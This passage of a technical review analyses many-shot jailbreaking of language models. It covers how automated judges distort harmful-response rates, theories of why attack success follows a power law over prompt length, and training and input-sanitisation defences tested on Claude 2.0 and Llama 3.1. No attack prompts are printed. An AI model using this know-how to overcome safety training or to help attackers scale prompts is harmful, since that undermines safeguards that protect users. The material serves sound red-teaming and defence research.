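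If each of the 200 requests counts once, the 95% intervals are about 25% to 38% and 1% to 5%, so chance can't explain the difference. However, the two figures come from different judges. HarmBench used its own trained classifier, while Anil and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same instructions. On 200,000 sample answers, GPT-4 disagreed with HarmBench's labels 9% of the time, and in 77% of those disagreements only the HarmBench label was "harmful", so GPT-4's harmful-response rate over the whole sample would be about 5 points lower. The change of judge therefore probably didn't create the gap, and may have narrowed it slightly.

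The 31% is close to the lowest of the four 128-shot rates in the first test, which range from 29% to 64%. The two tests used different requests, demonstrations and judges, so their rates don't need to match. The repeat confirms that the effect doesn't depend on one private set of questions or one codebase. However, the same team ran both tests on the same model, and Anil and colleagues call the repeat an unofficial attempt at replication.

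### Demonstrations on a different topic

The first test also included prompts whose demonstrations came from different categories than the final request. For most categories, the harmful-response rate at a given number of shots was lower than with matching demonstrations, but it still rose steadily with more shots. The result also depended on which demonstrations the prompt contained, and the attack failed for at least one mismatched combination.

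A harmful-response rate depends on both the model and the prompts, so a low rate in one category may only show that the demonstrations were a poor match for that category. Anil and colleagues give this warning about their HarmBench results, where the categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest distinct requests and so were the least represented among the demonstrations.

### What an imperfect judge does to a rate

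Long answers need a judge, unlike answers to yes-or-no questions. For the misuse requests, Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 with about 12 hand-labelled examples to classify each answer as a refusal or potentially harmful. This classifier was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled answers.

The effect of the remaining errors depends on their type. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula with two accuracy figures. Applied to harmful responses, the sensitivity q₁ is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the specificity q₀ is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

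(q₀ + q₁ − 1)·θ + (1 − q₀)

The table shows the reported rate for two judges, each equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers.

| True rate | Reported, 98% accurate | Reported, 91% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 74.6% |

When harmful answers are rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless answers can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it would report a true rate of 1% as about 3%. When harmful answers are common, missed cases outnumber false alarms, and the reported rate is too low.

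The refusal classifier can't have performed quite like the judge in the middle column. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce about five flags per 256 harmless answers, but prompts of 1 to 8 shots in the violent and illegal-goods categories produced only one flag in 2,048 answers. The classifier must therefore correctly recognise far more than 98% of the plain refusals typical of short prompts, and most of its errors must occur on other answers. If those errors are mainly missed harmful answers, the high rates in the table are slightly too low. For example, if the classifier caught 96% of harmful answers, a true rate of 76% would produce the 73% reported for deception at 205 shots.

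Lee and colleagues also give a correction, first published by the statisticians Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which solves the formula for the true rate:

θ = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 98%, a reported 5.86% becomes 4.0%, and 1.17% becomes slightly negative. A negative rate is impossible, which in this case is another sign that the assumed specificity is too low. The correction requires separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty widens the interval around the corrected rate. Anil and colleagues give only the combined accuracy, so readers can't correct the rates in their table.

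Judge errors can also change the apparent shape of the curve. False alarms keep the reported rate above zero at short lengths, which looks like the flat beginning of a bounded power law. Missed cases keep it below 100% at long lengths, which looks like a floor in −ln(rate). With no false alarms and a sensitivity of 90%, the reported rate would level off at 90% even if the model always complied, and fitting the power law to −ln(rate) would give a K of about 0.11. A plateau in sampled rates is therefore weak evidence that a model resists longer prompts unless the researchers know how many harmful answers their judge misses.

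### How reliable judges have proved since 2024

Later studies of judges on other attacks give reason for caution about the low end of these curves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common evaluators to identical answers, 1,040 of which one author labelled by hand. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the harmful-response rate was 5.0% according to the hand labels, 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The two tools' values of −ln(rate) differ by 1.4, almost as much as Claude 2.0's value for deception changed between 8 and 16 shots.

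The tools' rates differed fourfold on the same answers because the HarmBench classifier missed many fake news articles and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Where a judge gave scores from 1 to 5, the rate also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The hand labels come from one person and aren't a perfect standard, but the fourfold difference doesn't depend on them.

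High overall agreement can hide such problems. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. When harmful answers are this rare, a judge that never flagged anything would still match 95% of the labels. For the same reason, the 91% agreement between GPT-4 and the HarmBench labels doesn't establish how well either one detects harmful answers. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence form affects refusals, reports that a newer open judge, WildGuard, agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 answers. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

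*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much lower accuracy when it compared four judges with more than 6,000 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the judges did only slightly better. But people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to classify and make up most of the answers at low shot counts. A judge could therefore score near chance on the remaining hard cases and still be 98% accurate on an ordinary mixture.

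The same study found the greatest inflation in methods that try a request many times and count one flagged answer as a success. The judge can raise a false alarm on each try, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one is 5% in 10 tries and 39% in 100. The table of Claude 2.0's rates appears to use one answer per question, which avoids this problem but makes the rates incomparable with results that count any success in several tries. *Mood Matters*, for example, counts a request as successful if any of ten answers is harmful. If the tries were independent and every question had the same probability of a harmful answer, the 1.17% rate for deception at 8 shots would become 11% on that measure.

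Switching judges can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. Relying on the consensus of several judges doesn't fully solve the problem, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

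Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. The refusal classifier for Claude 2.0 separated refusals from potentially harmful answers, so its rates measure how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted judges recognise refusals well but overrate answers that agree to help and then provide nothing. One judge gave such answers an average score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite instructions to treat them as harmless.

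The most important requirement for a curve over prompt lengths is that the judge makes the same kinds of error at every length. Answers given after 205 demonstrations imitate them and may look quite different from answers given after two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models. Using one set for several prompt lengths needs the same justification. A constant error rate could hardly produce a rise from 1% to 73%, but a judge whose errors changed with prompt length could alter the fitted exponent. A few hundred hand-labelled answers at each length would be enough to detect a large change in the judge's errors.

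## Theories of why the curve has this shape

Forecasts for longer prompts depend on why the NLL falls, and a formula can fit the NLL from 1 to 128 shots without explaining this. If random variation between shots averages out inside the model, the NLL should approach a limit at a fixed rate. If the model infers from the prompt which behaviour to follow, its answers should change fairly suddenly once the evidence outweighs its initial preference. The power law could also come partly from averaging over many questions, in which case individual questions need not follow one.

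### Averaging inside an attention head

Anil and colleagues derive a power law from a simplified transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), which it updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and outputs the weighted average of the information it takes from them.

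In the simplified model, the early layers gather the information in each shot onto that shot's last token. One attention head in a middle layer then weights these tokens equally and passes their average to the final question. The remaining layers use that average and the question to produce an answer. In the paper's harmless example, the shots pair banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, and the final question is "sky". The head's output would represent something like "name the colour". The model simplifies findings from 2023 that a single vector can represent the task in prompts with about ten shots.

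Let vᵢ be the vector that the head would output if it attended only to shot i. With n shots, the output is

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The shots are a random sample of possible demonstrations, so hₙ is a sample average. Let v be the average over all possible demonstrations, and let Q be the covariance matrix, which measures how widely single shots scatter around v. The error hₙ − v has mean zero and covariance Q/n, so quadrupling the number of shots halves its typical size.

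Let x represent the final question and f everything the later layers do, so that the probability of the harmful answer is f(x + hₙ). When hₙ is close to v, a Taylor expansion approximates this probability using the derivatives of f at x + v:

f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + D·(hₙ − v) + ½(hₙ − v)ᵀH(hₙ − v)

D contains the first derivatives and H the second derivatives. Over many random draws of shots, the term with D averages to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. The term with H remains because it depends on squared errors, which shrink as 1/n. The average is therefore

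E[f(x + hₙ)] ≈ f(x + v) + tr(HQ)/(2n)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Anil and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which affects the height of the curve but not the exponent. The harmful answer becomes more likely with more shots only if tr(HQ) is negative, meaning that scatter between shots reduces its probability on average.

The gap between the probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the gap between the NLL and its limit, as long as the probability's limit is above zero. In the formula NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K, α is therefore 1 and K is −ln f(x + v). The probability's limit can be below 100%. For example, if the vectors are single numbers with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and f is the standard logistic function, the probability is about 94.4% with 10 shots and 95.2% with 100, and its limit is 95.3%.

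Anil and colleagues also describe another way to get the same exponent. Every prompt begins with a special start token, which receives some of the head's attention. If its attention score is lower than each shot's by δ, and v₀ is the vector it contributes, the output without sampling noise is

hₙ = (e^(−δ)·v₀ + n·v) / (n + e^(−δ))

Its distance from v shrinks as 1/(1 + n/n_c), where n_c is e^(−δ). This is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1. It levels off at both ends, which partly addresses the earlier objection from Arora and colleagues, but that objection still applies to the averaging of noise.

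The fixed exponent is harder to defend because fitted exponents vary with the task and, in Anthropic's comparison, with model size. In the earlier example, the NLL for misuse requests falls from 560 to 400 over 64 shots. With an exponent of 1, almost 90% of that drop would come in the first 8 shots, bringing the NLL to 418. A straight line on the log-log plot would put it at 473 after 8 shots, and the published curves for these requests look much more like the straight line.

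Claude 2.0's sampled deception rates are less decisive. A hand-chosen curve with an exponent of 1 and a floor of 0.2, −ln(rate) = 44/n + 0.2, gives rates of 41%, 58% and 66% at 64, 128 and 205 shots. The measured rates were 37%, 51% and 73%. The earlier fit, with an exponent of 0.76 and no floor, is closer, but 256 answers per point are too few to rule out the hand-chosen curve with much confidence.

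The derivation also covers only the last part of the approach, where hₙ is already near v, so it can't be relied on for the rise from 0.005% to nearly 100% seen on the psychopathy questions. Uneven attention might produce smaller exponents. If a head concentrated on some shots, so that the effective number of shots grew only as √n, the exponent would be 0.5. But no one has explained why attention should be uneven in just that way.

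Anil and colleagues leave tests of the mechanism to future work. The closest they come to direct evidence is an experiment that replaced the user and assistant labels with unrelated words. The model's internal vectors for those words gradually aligned with the correct speaker, even when they started out reversed. This shows that context changes internal representations step by step, but not that an attention head averages over shots. A more specific test would measure how much results vary between random draws of shots. If a head is averaging, that variation should shrink roughly as 1/√n near the limit.

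### Bayesian updating between behaviours

Arora and colleagues assume instead that a model has learned several behaviours and uses the prompt as evidence about which one applies. Each behaviour m has a prior ρₘ, its weight before any demonstrations, and gives the demonstrated answer a probability pₘ. By Bayes' theorem, each shot multiplies a behaviour's weight by pₘ, after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The probability of the next demonstrated answer is the weighted average

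P(n) = Σ ρₘ·pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ·pₘⁿ

where both sums run over all the behaviours. The derivation treats all the demonstrations as identical.

The version they fit to data is

P(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(sn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(sn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(sn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(sn)]

P⁺ is the probability of the demonstrated answer under the demonstrated behaviour, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. The priors of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternatives are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. The efficiency s sets how much evidence each shot provides, since shots can contain many tokens and some are more informative than others.

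Suppose there are two behaviours, complying and refusing. The harmful answer has a probability of 90% under complying and 1% under refusing. Complying has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and s is 0.05.

| Shots | Weight on complying | Probability of the harmful answer | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.52 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.18 |
| 16 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.18 |
| 32 | 57.3% | 52.0% | 0.65 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 0.11 |
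| 128 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 0.11 |

The answers hardly change over the first 16 shots, although each shot raises the odds of complying by 25%. Most of the visible change comes between 16 and 32 shots. The curve then levels off at P⁺ = 0.9, which gives the negative log-likelihood a floor of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

The two behaviours have equal weight when

n = ln(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / (s·ln(P⁺/P⁻))

which is about 31 shots in this example. If safety training lowered the prior for complying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and changed nothing else, the crossing would move to about 61 shots. Under this law, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer at the outset adds only 30 or so shots to the prompt needed to bring it out.

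The law is hard to reconcile with the data for long prompts, however. Once complying has most of the weight, the weight on refusing shrinks by about 20% with each further shot, so the probability approaches its limit exponentially. If P⁺ were 100%, the NLL would also fall exponentially, and its line on a log-log plot would bend downwards, but Anil and colleagues found straight lines on the personality questions.

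The comparison of formulas described earlier can't resolve this, because errors in probabilities hardly change when a tiny NLL becomes even smaller. On real models, Arora and colleagues found the largest gap between the Bayesian law and the plain power law for Google's Gemma 7B on harmful requests, with errors of 42% and 63% respectively. A logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation also had an error of 42%.

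Their small models trained on artificial text are a better test of what the parameters mean. The training text came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, which are random sources that emit symbols while moving between hidden states. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected from the equal shares, and the efficiency generally rose with the length of each demonstration. However, part of the law's success comes from restricting its parameters. When extrapolating from the first 5% of the curve, the simplified version had an error of 4.9%, while a full version with a separate probability for each pair of sources had an error of 18.2%.

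Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit about equally well. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* applies a similar idea to models that also accept images.

### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

The Bayesian law separates a behaviour's prior probability from the model's knowledge of how to perform it. Safety training could change either one. Enough demonstrations will restore the behaviour if only the prior has fallen, but not if the model has lost the knowledge.

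Arora and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the artificial models on text from only one of the five sources. They varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pre-training data. They then showed the models demonstrations from every source and fitted the law again.

A small amount of fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but left most of the knowledge of the other sources intact, so demonstrations could still bring back the suppressed behaviour. With more fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and the probabilities for the suppressed sources also fell. The knowledge changed after about the same amount of data in models of every size, but the prior took more data to change in larger models. Enough fine-tuning could therefore suppress the behaviour even when the prompt contained demonstrations, although larger models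 needed more.

The comparison used the same total training computation for every model. When Arora and colleagues instead gave every model the same number of training steps, the smaller ones were undertrained, which exaggerated the effect of size.

They repeated the test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from the other four. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO also lowered the fitted probabilities for the favoured source, damaging knowledge the training was meant to preserve. This is a known failure of DPO, which rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two outputs, and that gap can widen even while both probabilities fall.

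The law became less accurate as these changes grew. Its average error was 2.8% for the original models, 7.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO. With the most supervised fine-tuning, it was about 11%. The division between prior and knowledge is therefore least reliable in the models with the strongest suppression.

Arora and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and includes safety training. The tuned model had lower fitted priors for harmful compliance and three undesirable personality traits, but with enough demonstrations the weight on those behaviours still rose close to 100%. They conclude that tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

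Their own fitted numbers make that conclusion look too strong. On the personality questions, the tuned model's efficiency s was between 24% and 42% of the base model's. Efficiency isn't part of the prior, though P⁺ and P⁻ also affect how much a shot changes the weights. On harmful requests, P⁺ was 0.39 in the tuned model and 0.85 in the base model, which corresponds to floors of 0.94 and 0.17.

The difference in P⁺ doesn't prove that tuning limits compliance, either. The harmful-request test measured the probability of one fixed opening, and a tuned model may comply using different words. The law also fits these curves poorly, with an average error of 19% for the tuned model. The results do support the narrower conclusion that instruction tuning left enough of the harmful behaviour in place for demonstrations to recover it.

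### A proof that some prompts must work

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) also use Bayesian updating to argue that if safety training leaves any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

Their proof gives every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. A model's score is the average over the sentences it generates. Like the account by Wei and colleagues, the proof treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture

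P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and w the weight of P₋ before any prompt.

The main theorem requires w to be above zero and the average score of P₋ to be at most some negative number γ. The components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that however much text P₋ has already produced, the log-probability of its next sentence must on average be more than β higher under P₋ than under P₊. Under these conditions, a prompt exists that brings the model's score as close to γ as desired, or below it. The model will then behave about as badly as P₋, though not every answer need be harmful.

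The proof uses text typical of P₋ as the prompt. On average, each sentence adds more than β to the log-odds of P₋ over P₊. The log-odds start near ln w, so about ln(1/w)/β sentences should be enough to make the two components equally likely. If w is one in a million and β is 0.5, that is about 28 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models that always receive a protective instruction first, and to conversations in which each user message has a limited length. These extensions also require a limit on how much the evidence varies from one sentence to another. Another theorem covers systems that generate several answers and select the best-behaved one, and it needs only the main assumptions.

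Any distribution can be written as some mixture, so the main restriction is distinguishability. This is awkward for developers, because the lower the probability P₊ assigns to harmful text, the more each harmful sentence in the prompt counts as evidence for P₋. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable in this sense.

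The theorem ignores who wrote the text in a prompt. A model might predict harmful answers within a dialogue that a user has pasted in, yet still refuse on its own turn. The dialogue would then provide little evidence about how the model itself should answer, and the theorem's assumptions might not hold. Experiments would have to show whether training can reliably produce this behavior.

In practice, the required prompt must also fit in the context window. The theorem supports the idea that a longer prompt can overcome a low prior, but it gives no reason to expect a power law. In the simplest case, where every sentence adds the same amount of evidence, it implies the same exponential approach as the law of Arora and colleagues.

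### Slower accumulation of evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* keeps the two competing behaviours but lets each further shot add less evidence. The log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

b + g·n^(1−α) + a·m

where b is the starting log-odds, g sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly each additional shot loses value. The last term describes activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. Here m is the size of the push and a its effect per unit. Steering changes the log-odds by the same amount at every prompt length, much as a different prior would.

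The behaviour becomes more likely than not at

n\* = [−(a·m + b)/g]^(1/(1−α))

With b = −7, g = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, n\* is 49 shots. The probability of a harmful response is 5% at 16 shots, 73% at 64 and 99% at 128. Doubling the required increase in log-odds from 7 to 14 quadruples n\* to 196. Under the plain Bayesian law, n\* would only double.

The main experiments used yes-or-no questions about three malevolent traits and two nihilistic beliefs, with up to 128 shots and several steering strengths. Across the five question sets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between predicted and measured crossing points was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the traits after a few shots, while a task with swapped sentiment labels required many more.

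The formula can predict behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The researchers didn't leave out prompt lengths in the same way, so these results don't test whether behaviour at 32 shots predicts behaviour at 128. Very strong steering also moved the answers back to chance, and steering had no clear effect in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

The formula doesn't explain the power law, because its derivation assumes the power law from Anil and colleagues. If the NLL of each successive shot, above any floor, is A·n^(−α), the sum over n shots is approximately A/(1 − α)·n^(1−α). The derivation uses this sum as the evidence for the demonstrated behaviour. In the resulting formula, however, the NLL falls faster than a power law at long lengths. The assumption and the formula both describe the NLL, so they can agree only approximately and over a limited range.

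The following table compares three ways evidence could accumulate. The three curves are invented, and each starts with log-odds of about −7 and gives the behaviour a 50% chance at 49 shots.

| Shots | NLL, evidence grows as n | NLL, evidence grows as √n | NLL, evidence grows as ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.86 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 16 | 4.72 | 3.05 | 2.14 |
| 49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 196 | 0.0000000008 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
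| 784 | below 10^(−45) | 0.0000000008 | 0.007 |

Only the last column gives a power law. If the log-odds are b + g·ln n, the odds are e^b·n^g, and once the behaviour is likely, the NLL is close to e^(−b)·n^(−g). A lower prior then raises the intercept, while the exponent depends on the strength of the evidence and can differ between tasks and models. This roughly matches the formatting experiment, where different speaker labels moved the intercept but not the slope. However, a power law requires the nth shot to add evidence in proportion to 1/n, and none of these theories explains why it would.

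In all three columns, harmful responses change abruptly from unlikely to likely when the number of shots is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so we can't identify the mechanism from a sudden rise alone. The long-prompt end of the NLL curve is more informative because the three forecasts differ there by many orders of magnitude.

*Belief Dynamics* also notes that its formula fits averages over many prompts better than the raw results. An average can have a different shape from the curves that make it up.

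### Power laws from repeated attempts

The clearest example of this is repeated attempts, where a researcher sends the same request many times and counts it as a success if any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for each request this probability falls exponentially with k.

The average chance of complete failure over many requests can fall much more slowly than the chance for a single request. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. For a single request with p = 0.5, the chance after 100 attempts is about 1 in 10^30.

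*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves a general condition under which this happens. If the share of requests with a success probability below p is proportional to p^ν for small p, the negative log of the average success rate after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−ν). With mild extra assumptions, the reverse also holds. Intuitively, most requests with a success probability well above 1/k have succeeded after k attempts, so the failures come mainly from requests with a probability below about 1/k, and their share is proportional to k^(−ν).

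The measured spread of success probabilities across 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests explained the power laws in the average failure rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It had given a harmful answer to every request within the available attempts, so it had no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the decline.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe both cases with one formula. Let the probability of a safe answer vary between prompts, with a highest possible value of e^(−μ). Suppose also that the share of prompts within a small relative distance ε of that maximum is c·ε^ν. The average probability that all k answers are safe is then approximately

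c·Γ(ν + 1)·e^(−kμ)·k^(−ν)

for large k, where Γ is the gamma function and its value here is a constant.

If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompts have some fixed chance of producing a harmful answer, μ is above 0 and the exponential term eventually outweighs the power law. For example, if the safest prompts produce safe answers 99% of the time and ν is 0.5, the exponential term contributes more than the power law to the slope on a log-log plot after about 50 attempts. At 90%, this happens after about 5 attempts.

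### Could averaging shape the curve over shots?

The theorem about attempts can't simply be applied to shots, because attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, while each new shot changes the prompt and therefore the distribution. Averaging could still help explain the curve's shape, since exponential curves that fall at different rates can average to a bounded power law, as described earlier.

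The Bayesian law may explain how these differences between questions arise. Suppose a model's log-odds of complying start at −L, and each shot adds evidence r, which depends on the final question. The model switches to complying after about L/r shots. If the share of questions with an evidence rate below r is proportional to r^ν for small r, the share on which the model hasn't switched after n shots is proportional to (L/n)^ν. When n is large, those questions account for most of the average NLL, so the average falls approximately as n^(−ν), even though the model switches abruptly on each question.

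This is a conjecture, because *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and Halder and colleagues explain power laws in the number of attempts, not the number of shots. If it is right, a lower prior would increase L and raise the curve without changing its exponent, and lowering the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would at least double the number of shots needed. The exponent would depend on the mix of questions and could be larger in models with fewer slow questions. These features make the conjecture attractive, but they match results that were already known, so they aren't independent tests of it.

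The power law would also eventually end if every question had an evidence rate above some minimum. Take three questions whose NLLs start at 4 and fall exponentially, at rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per shot. Their average is 3.40 at 1 shot, 2.09 at 10 and 0.82 at 100, which could look like a gradual decline. By 1,000 shots it is 0.009, because even the slowest question has nearly reached zero. Measurements that follow straight lines up to 128 shots can't rule out such a drop at higher shot counts.

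Researchers could test whether averaging creates the power law by using one set of prompts to identify the slowest tenth of the questions, then removing those questions from a second set. If it does, the curve for the remaining questions should eventually bend downwards. If the evidence for each question instead accumulates as ln n, removing the slowest questions should lower the curve but leave it straight.

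## Training and prompt-defence experiments

A defence against many-shot jailbreaking can raise the intercept of the NLL curve, reduce its exponent or lift its floor. As explained earlier, when K is 0 the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

A defence that multiplies C by m therefore multiplies the number of shots needed by m^(1/α). When α is 0.76, the value fitted earlier to Claude 2.0's deception rates, doubling C multiplies the number of shots by about 2.5. Halving α squares the number of shots. The table shows how many shots it takes to bring the NLL down to an eighth of the original C.

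| Exponent α | Shots needed | Shots needed after C doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.25 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

With a floor, L − K takes the place of L in the formula.

Anil and colleagues judge defences by this standard. They accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a product with a limited context window, since a small rise on the log-log plot multiplies the prompt length an attack needs. But they found that combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, so they doubt that a defence will last if it doesn't change the exponent.

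### Training that raised the curve without flattening it

Anil and colleagues first measured a model at several stages of ordinary safety training. They used the insult test during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the harmful answers became less likely (a higher intercept), but extra shots still raised their probability at about the same rate (an unchanged exponent).

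The caption to these plots says that training decreased the intercept, but the main text says that training increased it. The main text must be right, because the caption also says that training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt had no demonstrations, and a less likely answer has a higher NLL.

Part of the rise in NLL during reinforcement learning could have been unrelated to safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, as a lower temperature does, and a prewritten answer can then become less likely only because the model assigns more probability to other wordings. To check this, Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's NLLs on the insult test at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve only a little compared with the rise during reinforcement learning.

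The researchers then trained models directly on many-shot prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with one to ten demonstrations, in which the example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmless or harmful. The target answer was harmless in all eight combinations. They tested the model on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations at several points during training, which used about a billion tokens.

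The reinforcement-learning experiment started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Many-shot prompts of up to ten shots replaced the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness. When the model complied with one, the preference model gave the answer a low score. Devoting up to half of all training prompts to these many-shot prompts made no qualitative difference.

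Both versions raised the intercept for harmful answers and left the exponent largely unchanged. Anil and colleagues conclude that a long enough prompt would still overcome the training. They don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning could work, but expect one without side effects to be hard to find.

The paper's conclusion is well supported for ordinary training, because Claude 2.0 had received that training and its sampled harmful-response rates still rose to between 39% and 73% at 205 shots. The evidence on targeted training is weaker because it consists of negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) of roughly 250 to 330 for long prepared answers. The earlier comparison with sampled rates showed that most of the fall in these NLLs can come from the model picking up the wording of the demonstrations. The NLL could therefore have kept falling even if targeted training had fixed the probability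 of complying at a low level for every prompt length.

The results for harmless answers fit this reading. After enough supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, and Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what such answers look like. It had not been trained on the harmful answers, so it could still learn their wording from the prompt. Sampling answers from the retrained models at 10, 30 and 200 shots would have shown whether compliance itself was still rising.

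### A flatter curve on Llama 3.1 8B

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a different result for the slope. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, so this isn't a fully independent test, but it uses a public model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before extra training, the NLL of prepared harmful answers from three data sources fell as the number of shots grew, matching the known pattern.

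The study combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model removes the standard markers for user and assistant turns from the user's text. An attacker then has to label the turns in some other way. Half of the many-shot training examples used the standard markers, and half placed an entire dialogue with invented labels inside one user message. Each example ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the study trained the model to predict only that ending.

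Each many-shot example contained 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers or 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults. The training set of about 4,000 examples also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities. One pass through this set at a low learning rate was enough.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested 0 to 48 shots on four datasets, with 100 final questions per dataset. Two datasets were held-out parts of the training collections, and the other two were new. The table gives the fitted slopes of the log of the NLL per token, with margins of error of 0.001 or 0.002. The published intercepts and end points imply that each slope is the change per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means more shots make the harmful answer more likely.

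| Test set | Untuned, invented labels | Fine-tuned, standard markers | Fine-tuned, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, as in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, first new set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, second new set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, as in training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Sanitisation alone significantly flattened the slope on the three sets of harmful requests but not on the insults. After fine-tuning, the slope was zero or positive on three of the four sets, so adding demonstrations no longer made the attack more effective at the lengths tested. On the remaining set, fine-tuning halved the sanitised model's slope. This is odd because that set came from the same collection as the training examples, so training should have worked best there.

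Ackerman and Panickssery also generated answers to the longest prompts and had two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge whether each answer was appropriate. The next table gives the share judged inappropriate, as a range where the judges differed. Most of the prompts had 48 shots, though one set apparently had only 28.

| Test set | Untuned, standard markers | Fine-tuned, standard markers | Untuned, invented labels | Fine-tuned, invented labels |
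|---|---|---|---|---|
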